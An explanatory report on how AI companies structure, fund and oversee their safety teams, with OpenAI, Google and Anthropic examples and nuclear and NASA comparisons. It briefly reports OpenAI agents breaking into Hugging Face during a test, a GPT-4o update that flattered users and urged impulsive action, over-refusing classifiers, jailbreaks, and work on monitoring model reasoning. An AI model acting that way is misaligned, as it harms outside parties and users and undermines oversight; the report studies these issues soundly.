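Even mild selection can mislead readers, though. Suppose a company runs 20 studies of its safeguards, and half produce unfavourable results. If it publishes all ten favourable studies and five of the unfavourable ones, two thirds of the published studies will be favourable, and an outsider cannot correct for the missing five. Researchers who hope to move to another laboratory or a university may also avoid subjects that might not get through review, because being unable to publish is "a career killer", as one scientist told the *Financial Times*.

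The pressure at DeepMind seems to have continued. Fortune (2026) reported in August that DeepMind had organised itself more tightly around improving and selling Gemini, and that some researchers thought this was displacing open-ended, long-term science. Five current and former employees linked recent departures to low morale, large cash offers from competitors and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they go public, among other causes. Safety researchers may react to these pressures differently from other scientists, so the report is only indirect evidence about safety work.

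### The 20% pledge

Experiments on frontier models need large numbers of specialised chips, which a company could otherwise use to train its next product or serve customers. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company made an unusually specific promise to dedicate "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

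The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by that July. If that was 100 units, the promised 20 would average five a year over four years. If OpenAI's total had grown to 1,000 units by the final year, those five would be 0.5% of it. The announcement was also vague about who would receive the computing power. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

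Even so, the team apparently received far less. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never got close to 20%. One recalled that nobody had explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

The team had to compete for chips in OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but according to Kahn's sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely turned them down. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source thought the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. A later investigation by *The New Yorker* put the team's share of chips at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's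 summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote as he left in May 2024 that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. The company didn't respond to Kahn's questions about the pledge. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, publicly thanked Leike, agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and called for a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. In Kahn's account of their reply, they didn't dispute Leike's claim about computing power.

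Kahn's sources were anonymous and may have shared a grievance. They also disagreed about timing. Five thought the shortage had worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever took part, while another thought the team had struggled from the start. If the shortage did worsen, internal politics was part of the cause, because the team had lost Sutskever, the one leader with enough influence to argue for its budget.

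Commercial incentives probably mattered too. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra shows that the company is willing to devote a lot of computing power to safety when a release depends on it. The Superalignment team was studying systems that didn't exist yet, so its request for computing power would have been easier to postpone every quarter than one from a team with a launch date.

### What ethics staff told interviewers

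Two interview studies describe how employees experienced such pressures. Both cover earlier teams that worked mostly on issues such as fairness and privacy in ordinary technology products, so the findings may not apply well to today's frontier safety teams.

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed "ethics owners", people in Silicon Valley companies whose job was to handle ethical questions. These people had to make ethics fit three beliefs already common around them: that talented engineers can work out the right answer for themselves, that most problems have a technical solution, and that whatever a company does has to make sense in the market. They could get a checklist or a training course adopted fairly easily, but found it much harder to argue that the company should give up a profitable product.

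In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues analysed interviews with technology workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. They found that companies' stated policies often had little connection with practice. The workers faced three main obstacles: product launches took priority, ethical improvements were hard to express in the metrics that companies used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on. Many got things done by persuading individual product teams. Raising objections was personally risky, especially for workers from marginalised groups.

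Both studies relied on small samples of people who agreed to talk, so they cannot show how common these experiences were. Managers might also have described some of these disputes as reasonable disagreements about priorities. But the obstacles closely resemble what happened with GPT-4o, where OpenAI had numbers from the positive user trials but none for its testers' unease.

A frontier safety team has some advantages over the ethics staff in these studies. It can measure jailbreaks, for example, and a published policy may require its approval. People who work on emotional reliance, or on how a model changes what its users believe, are in a position much closer to that of the ethics staff.

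### What commercial use pays for

Companies have built most of the strong safeguards described so far, largely because of commercial use. That is a reason to doubt that safety research would be better off away from companies, despite the problems above.

Revenue from sales funds safeguards on a scale that few grants could match, including the dull work of making them tolerable to users. The prototype of Anthropic's classifiers refused so many ordinary requests that it would have driven customers away, which gave the company's researchers a strong incentive to reduce refusals. Their success also made the classifiers a better safety measure, because a company will eventually switch off a filter that its customers hate.

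Real use also provides data that labs can't produce themselves. The sycophancy in a GPT-4o update came to light only after ordinary users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Market pressure worked fairly well in this case, but only because users could see the fault and found it annoying.

Safeguard failures can do a company serious harm, which gives it a reason of its own to work on preventing jailbreaks. In June 2026, Sherwood News reported, Anthropic disabled two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all users days after releasing them. The American government had ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals and had given it what Anthropic described as verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reportedly bypassed some of Fable's restrictions.

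But the penalty may have had little to do with the danger. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and thought it would also work on other companies' models. The company was also already suing the government over a separate dispute with the Pentagon. If penalties depend partly on politics, companies learn to avoid trouble with officials, which only partly overlaps with preventing harm.

### Harms that cost the company little

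Commercial pressure improves safety most when failures are frequent, quick and visible to a paying customer, and much less when harms are rare. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model will help cause a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year. A safeguard that halves the chance would save society $50 million a year on average, so it would be worth paying $20 million a year for. But if the company expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, because victims can't trace the disaster to its model or can't win in court, the safeguard saves it just $5 million a year. A manager who looks only at the company's accounts will turn it down, and will look right in 999 years out of 1,000 because no disaster will have happened.

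Delayed harms pose a similar problem. If a chatbot gradually makes some users dependent on it, the company earns money from them for months or years before anyone can measure the damage. Strauss and colleagues treat lawsuits as an early sign of such harms, and cite claims that Character.AI's companion bots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. They also found that AI companies' risk disclosures concentrate on malicious users and give little attention to harm from ordinary, profitable use. That is understandable, since a company can ban a malicious user without losing much revenue.

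Other harms fall on people who never chose the product. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that Hugging Face wasn't taking part in. Someone who receives a convincing fraudulent message written by a model can't punish the model's developer by cancelling a subscription. Such people need regulators or courts to make the company pay, and someone first has to find out which model caused the harm.

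Biological weapons are a serious counterexample to all of this. The harm would be rare and would mostly fall on outsiders, but companies guard against misuse in this area better than in almost any other. Company policies, government testers and worried employees all singled it out, and together they seem to have outweighed the ordinary commercial incentives.

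## Where have AI companies placed their safety teams?

Employees who worry about a model have more influence if they report to someone who can delay its release. OpenAI has formed and broken up several separate safety teams since 2023, and in July 2026 it put its safety staff under a vice president of research and safety. About two months later, Google was due to move a team of about 90 people out of its main AI research division. Anthropic has several safety groups, and its main safety policy makes one officer responsible for carrying it out.

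### OpenAI's separate teams

In 2023 OpenAI set up two teams, Superalignment and Preparedness, to deal with dangers from advanced AI. Preparedness tested OpenAI's own models for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, biological threats and greater autonomy, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Superalignment mostly did research on future systems, while Preparedness worked closer to release decisions.

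OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it, when the team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its research. It gave a similar reason for a much larger change two years later.

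OpenAI then made John Schulman, a co-founder who had helped lead the training of its language models, responsible for safety work. He left for Anthropic that August, saying he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI wasn't the reason.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI in April, told *Fortune* that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He said the others had given up one by one as the company turned towards products. This was an estimate from a critic who no longer worked there, but OpenAI had clearly lost several of its best-known safety researchers.

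In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Miles Brundage, the team's leader, announced this as he left OpenAI. The team's staff moved to other teams, according to Fortune (2024).

OpenAI's Preparedness team survived but kept changing leaders. In mid-2024, OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to AI reasoning work. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over that July. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that he later stepped down without a public announcement from the company. He had become what he called an intern on a healthcare team because he wanted to build things again after years in management.

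OpenAI also created Mission Alignment in September 2024, under Joshua Achiam. It disbanded the team in February 2026 and made Achiam its "chief futurist". He resigned in early July. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* describes Mission Alignment as the apparent successor to Superalignment. That comparison is loose, because Altman had asked Achiam to look after the company's mission and culture, a much broader job than technical research on controlling AI.

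### OpenAI puts safety under research

On 10 July 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI was merging the management of its safety and research teams. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), all the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over his job on an interim basis.

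Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the change in a memo to staff, saying that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever because the company was training models more often and releasing them faster. He also told *Wired* that safety needed to be part of frontier-model development, with an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

Chen's reason fits the Hugging Face break-in, which happened long before any launch review. But the reorganisation wasn't a response to the break-in, which began the day after *Wired* published its report. The early warnings from May and June had reached some staff by then, though Chen's memo, as reported, doesn't refer to them.

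*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the change as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Chen's promise in 2026 to give safety staff an early role in decisions suggests that the first attempt had not secured them one. The problem may have returned because the number of models grew, but OpenAI hasn't published anything that would let outsiders check.

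Other safety leaders left that summer. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). People leave for better offers or because a reorganisation has removed their job, as well as in protest. Some made their reasons clear. David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major launches, resigned in early October and published an essay in *The Atlantic* calling the company's culture broken.

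Madry came back the same month, after leaving OpenAI in May. He said AI progress had entered a different phase and that safety had to become a central priority. He would work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, on how the pace of progress should affect the company's strategy. The role gave an experienced safety official access to one of OpenAI's most senior researchers, but it was advisory, and no return to running Preparedness was announced.

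### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the claim in The Next Web and gave OpenAI's stated reason as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. The next day an OpenAI spokesperson told the site, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web added the denial and admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* didn't withdraw its report.

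The two sides agree on most of what happened but disagree over whether the staff involved still form a team. Senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI lists the risks as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement, and says the leaders of all three areas report to Jain.

Dividing the old Preparedness team's work among three groups could affect how OpenAI finds certain dangers. Constantin argued that no single team could now assess a model's risks as a whole. For example, a model might be only moderately good at hacking and at working unsupervised, but much more dangerous because it can do both. Jain could notice such a combination because the leaders of all three groups report to her, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work. Whether the old team would have noticed it sooner depends on how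 often the three groups compare results, which OpenAI hasn't said.

Some decisions also go beyond Jain and Glaese. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves open which cases either body would see. The committee would be a much stronger check if it had to review every model at the "Critical" level than if Glaese's staff could choose which cases to send.

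### Google moves a team the other way

In *Building for our AI future*, a 2024 company post, Google announced that it was moving its Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind, its main AI research division. It wanted them closer to where it builds and scales its models. Google had already moved other responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety team, which was increasing its work on testing.

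Google was to move about 90 members of DeepMind's responsibility team to its global affairs organisation in early September 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Global affairs handles the company's lobbying and public policy. Some of the 90 may have been among the people Google moved into DeepMind in 2024, and the reason it gave then counts against moving them away from the models.

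Employees worried that the team would lose independence and be less able to find risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they feared losing access. Blueprint supports whistleblowers, so it has reason to take such complaints seriously.

Both reports date from before the planned move, so these were predictions. The worry about access is easier to check. If the team can still test unfinished models, read the results of internal evaluations and talk to the people training them, its place on the organisation chart may matter less. Independence is harder to judge. The team would work beside people whose job includes persuading governments that Google's AI is safe, but its colleagues at DeepMind were under their own pressure to finish the next model.

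The move also covered only the testing of new models for risks, which is different from the longer-term research of Neel Nanda's interpretability group. Even so, Google was taking this testing out of its research division in the same summer that OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive.

DeepMind was changing leaders at the time. Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced on 5 August that Demis Hassabis would stop running the division he had co-founded. He became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and stayed on as DeepMind's chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. Hassabis wanted to give up daily management to concentrate on long-term questions about AGI. Safety researchers who stayed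 in DeepMind therefore also had a new leader.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic divides safety work among several groups. Alignment researchers study why models misbehave and how to train them better. The Safeguards team builds and runs protections against misuse, including classifiers. The Frontier Red Team tests how dangerous new models could be. Leike joined the alignment researchers in May 2024, within weeks of leaving OpenAI.

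The Responsible Scaling Policy also creates a role that spans these groups. Under the October 2024 version, the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve decisions to train or release a model when those decisions depend on the model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The officer also makes sure the policy gets enough resources, receives staff reports of possible violations, and must promptly tell the board about any breach that creates a serious risk of catastrophe. Staff can report anonymously, and complaints about the officer go to the board.

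Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the job that month, so Anthropic didn't separate this check from its research leadership. A co-founder may find it easier than a middle manager to stop a launch. But Kaplan also had a large personal stake in the company's success, and he would have been judging models that grew out of research he helped lead. The power to go to the board matters most if the person who holds it is willing to use it against colleagues.

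### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni worked on monitoring models through their written reasoning, and Wang had co-led the company's programme on safety cases. Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

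The firings followed a leak. On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the Hindustan Times version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that OpenAI's security staff then asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving the site any confidential information, and the three researchers deny sharing any with outsiders.

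At least Korbak and Balesni had work reasons to talk to Greenblatt. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak was METR's contact at OpenAI. Balesni and Greenblatt had each written a proposal that companies should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from his proposal before sharing it.

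OpenAI's research leaders said on 9 October that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that OpenAI had fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints their statement in full. The company also told NPR that each researcher had broken its policies more than once and that the problem wasn't limited to dealings with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI didn't say what information they had mishandled.

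The researchers say that OpenAI gave them little explanation, none of it in writing:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company suspected him of leaking.
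- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes.

The charge against Wang is especially unclear because an OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did afterwards, but she says she shared nothing.

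Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. They also asked for written rules on how employees may work with such groups. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

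Agreement on the recommendations doesn't settle why OpenAI fired them. The two accounts conflict most directly over the company's policies, which OpenAI calls clear but the letter describes staff developing "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can have firm rules about secrets and still leave employees unsure how to handle a new kind of investigation. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the rules as they stood that summer, without revealing anything about the three.

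In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers over alleged leaks. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov had spent time there, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later claimed he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, thinks this history makes suspicion of OpenAI reasonable, but accepts that a company with good reasons for a dismissal may have legal and practical grounds for keeping them private.

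The case also bears on the reporting line OpenAI had created in July. During the METR investigation, Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. Both concerns were reasonable, but Glaese was responsible for research as well as safety, so she had to protect OpenAI's secrets while supporting the investigation.

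Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. This account is second-hand, and he would be more likely to hear from people who were upset. Still, at least some employees probably became more cautious after seeing three colleagues lose their jobs over contacts whose limits they didn't know.

OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, an AI research non-profit, partly answered the letter. OpenAI pre-approves the employees who may speak freely with Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors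 seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that refusal limits the findings, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI said that no standards for such work existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more people.

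These terms are clearer than what the three researchers described, but they may discourage an employee who wants to raise a problem discreetly. Anthropic took a different approach in October. It told staff that they should share information with METR by default, except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak.

### Changes by company

| Company | Date | Change | Whom safety staff report to |
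|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | Forms Superalignment and Preparedness | Leike and Sutskever (Superalignment); Madry (Preparedness) |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | Dissolves Superalignment | Schulman takes charge of safety work |
| OpenAI | October 2024 | Disbands AGI Readiness | Leaders of the teams that take in its staff |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | Disbands Mission Alignment | No new line announced |
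| OpenAI | July 2026 | Joins the management of safety and research | Jain, who reports to Glaese |
| OpenAI | Late July 2026 | Gives Preparedness work to leaders in existing teams; denies disbanding the team | Jain |
| Google | 2024 | Moves Responsible AI teams from Google Research to DeepMind | DeepMind |
| Google | September 2026 (planned) | Moves about 90 responsibility staff out of DeepMind | Global affairs |
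| Anthropic | October 2024 | Makes Kaplan Responsible Scaling Officer | Their own groups; they can report policy breaches to Kaplan |

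## Should safety research and safeguard development be combined or separated?

When OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026, some people saw better coordination and others saw a loss of independence. Both could be right, because a company has three separate decisions to make:

- whether the same people should do safety research and build safeguards
- whether the two kinds of work should share a budget and a manager
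- whether the people who build a safeguard should also approve its release

A company can combine safety research and safeguard development in some respects and separate them in others. The Google DeepMind researchers who studied probes also worked out how to make them practical for Gemini, but somebody else could still have decided whether to deploy them. OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own staff and leaders but competed for chips in the company's ordinary budget. Most good arguments for combining the two are about who does the work, while the most serious arguments for separating them are about who approves it, so the two sides often address different questions.

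### The case for combining

A safety team that arrives at the end of development can still find problems, but the developers have already made many of the decisions that shaped the model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* gives this as the argument for putting safety researchers beside the people who build the models. If the training rewards caused a problem, fixing it late may mean retraining the model, and a team with a launch date will be tempted to add a filter instead. The Hugging Face break-in, which came long before any launch review, also supports the argument.

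But being close to the work wasn't enough in that case, because OpenAI's staff saw early warnings and still let the evaluation continue. Safety staff who share a deadline with the builders may also start to share the builders' view of which risks are acceptable. A company can give them early access without a shared manager, by letting them read training plans and test unfinished models.

Combining the two also exposes research to the constraints of a product. Anthropic's prototype classifiers, for example, were hard to break but refused too much ordinary traffic to be usable. A researcher who knows such limits from the start can avoid spending a year on a method that no product could use. The danger is that a manager applies the same limits to all research. A study of why models conceal their intentions doesn't have to meet a product's speed requirements, and a manager who asks only what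 can go into the next model will always choose a new filter over it. That is a good reason to be careful about a shared manager, but a weak reason to keep researchers from spending part of their time on products.

A joint team also gives each safeguard an owner, which outside research often lacks, but owners have to do maintenance. Suppose a team of ten builds one safeguard a year, and each safeguard needs one person full time to retrain it, block new jailbreaks and deal with complaints. After five years, half the team is doing maintenance, even though nobody decided to halve the research. Handing safeguards to a separate engineering team avoids this, but the engineers have to understand each method well enough to notice when it stops working. The inventors probably need to stay involved for some months after the handover.

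### The case for separating

Launches have deadlines and long-term research usually doesn't, so a manager responsible for both will keep borrowing researchers for the next launch. Each reassignment may be sensible. Anthropic, for example, had good reasons to worry about security when it moved some researchers to safeguards and security in the spring of 2026. But a group that gives up researchers for every emergency won't finish projects that take three years.

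The Superalignment team's closure weakens the case for separate teams, because being separate didn't protect it. Separation may even have made the team easier to close, since no product depended on it. A budget that other teams couldn't reopen every quarter would have helped it more than being separate did. So this argument mainly supports protecting money and computing power, which a company could also do for researchers who work alongside product engineers.

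Separation might also make it easier to report bad news. A researcher who finds that a safeguard fails may delay a launch. If the manager of that launch also decides the researcher's pay, the researcher has a reason to understate the failure or to run one more test before reporting it. Korbak and colleagues wrote after their dismissal from OpenAI that safety staff see risks before anyone else, and that being free to discuss them without fear is itself a safety mechanism. OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising concerns. A company can still dismiss members of a separate team. Written rules about what researchers may tell the board, colleagues and outsiders would protect them in either kind of team. A researcher who works far from the product may also see fewer failures, and so have less bad news to report.

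The argument for separating approval from development seems harder to answer. People who have spent a year on a filter want it to work, and they have mostly tested it against attacks they thought of themselves, while a reviewer outside the project has no reputation tied to it. Companies are often vague about who gives approval. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve safety policies they studied use phrases such as "may consider" about steps as serious as pausing development, and that it isn't clear who makes the final decision or can veto it.

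Defenders of a combined structure can reply that independent judges know less than the builders. The builders know which tests they rushed and which results surprised them, and they choose what to put in the report. An approver without technical staff must take that report on trust, so the approval adds little. This is a serious problem and a reason to give the approver engineers, data and time, but it doesn't make the builders better judges of their own work.

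### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that flattered users, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, is a useful test of these arguments. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

For an update like this, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training separately and then combines them in one model. This update changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, and added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

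OpenAI ran automated tests of the combined model on subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tracked problems such as deception, but mostly did not let them block a launch. In A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users, the small group that got the new model seemed to like it.

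Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some thought it felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI trusted the user trials and launched the model, a decision it called wrong a week later. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the fault was clear. Staff changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the fault could affect many people within a few days.

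Some aspects of the GPT-4o sycophancy episode support combining research and product work. OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy in the model for a while, but the company hadn't incorporated its research on related problems into its release tests. If one of those researchers had worked on the update, the team might have had a sycophancy score to compare with the user ratings. The researcher might also have asked what would happen when the company rewarded a model for pleasing people. Someone brought in only to approve the finished update couldn't easily have provided the score or raised the question in time.

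The decision to launch supports separate authority. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers. To see why it matters who decides, suppose that a decision-maker should hold back an update whenever

chance that the warning is right × harm if it is right > cost of delay

Suppose delaying an update by a week costs $2 million and releasing a bad one does $20 million of harm. The decision-maker should then wait whenever a warning about the update has more than a 10% chance of being right. If three quarters of the harm falls on users and the decision-maker counts only the company's share, the threshold rises to 40%. When a few experts say that a model feels off, the chance that they are right could easily be between 10% and 40%. Someone whose job doesn't depend on launch dates or user ratings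 is more likely to use the 10% threshold.

An independent approver might also have let the update through. Test results were good, users were happy, and there were only a few comments about tone, so I doubt that many careful outsiders would have seen a strong case for stopping it. The process needed both the missing test and someone with the power to act on the testers' doubts.

OpenAI's changes addressed the testing and partly addressed the power to block a launch. The company started adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These rules make a tester's warning harder to dismiss, but OpenAI didn't announce a new, independent person to apply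 them, so the people who want to launch could still decide that a warning isn't serious enough.

The case is also unusual because OpenAI could undo the mistake in about a day. It can't take back instructions for a weapon once somebody has copied them. Learning from users after release is reasonable for faults that users notice and a company can reverse. Separate approval becomes more valuable as faults become harder to notice or reverse.

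### Reactor safety before and after 1974

The United States once made a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), responsible for both promoting and regulating a dangerous technology. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over as regulator, a growing number of critics argued during the 1960s that the AEC's rules on reactor safety, radiation and plant siting weren't strict enough.

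Safety research made the conflict harder to ignore. In the Semiscale experiments of the early 1970s, engineers simulated a broken pipe in a small model of a reactor's cooling system. About 90% of the emergency cooling water escaped through the break without reaching the core. The model arguably didn't represent a full-size reactor well, but the result cast doubt on a system meant to prevent a meltdown. Because the AEC was also encouraging utilities to build reactors, it tried to settle the matter quickly and quietly with interim standards, whereas a pure regulator could have investigated it in the open. Public hearings followed anyway and took about two years.

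The AEC's researchers did their job here by running the test, and they got an unwelcome result. The people who had to decide how to respond were the ones with a conflict of interest.

By the time the US Atomic Energy Commission was split up, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history of the breakup, dates the start of the two successor agencies to 19 January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over development, then became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

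The Act left some research with the developers, but it also created a research office inside the NRC so that the regulator could check safety claims with its own experiments. This is a fairly direct answer to the complaint that independent judges know too little.

Even so, removing the conflict of interest between promoting reactors and approving them didn't guarantee that the NRC would build its own research into its rules. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the AEC began and the NRC published in 1975, found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that had dominated the hearings. The NRC's licensing staff were still concentrating mainly on large breaks in March 1979, when a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted.

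The 1974 Act is a precedent more for outside regulation of AI companies than for an internal department. It separated one government agency from another, while private utilities owned most of the plants. An approver inside OpenAI or Google would still work for the company that wants to launch. Reactor designs also changed slowly enough for a hearing to last two years, whereas an AI developer may release several models in that time.

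### Columbia

NASA's safety staff are a closer comparison, because they worked inside the organisation they had to check. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

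While Columbia was in orbit, engineers assessing damage to the shuttle asked for pictures of it, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The accident investigation board thought managers should instead have had to show that the shuttle was safe. Safety staff were present in the groups handling the problem but said very little.

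The investigators attributed this silence largely to money and reporting lines. The shuttle programme paid for the safety services it received, so the safety experts depended on the people they were supposed to challenge. One manager at Johnson Space Center held safety roles for the centre, the programme and headquarters at the same time, and was expected to assess his own activities independently. Reviewers had already criticised the lack of independence after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, and again in 1990 and 1999.

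The board recommended an independent technical authority that NASA headquarters would fund directly and that would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, in a report by Graham Warwick. The authority would set the technical standards, have the sole power to grant exceptions, analyse hazards across the whole shuttle and verify that each launch was ready.

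The same chapter also contains evidence against separation, although people who favour separation like to cite this recommendation. The board found that system safety engineering had too little influence on the shuttle's design because NASA kept it apart from mainstream engineering. The board wanted an approver that understood the technology and owned the requirements, rather than a safety office that only commented on other people's work.

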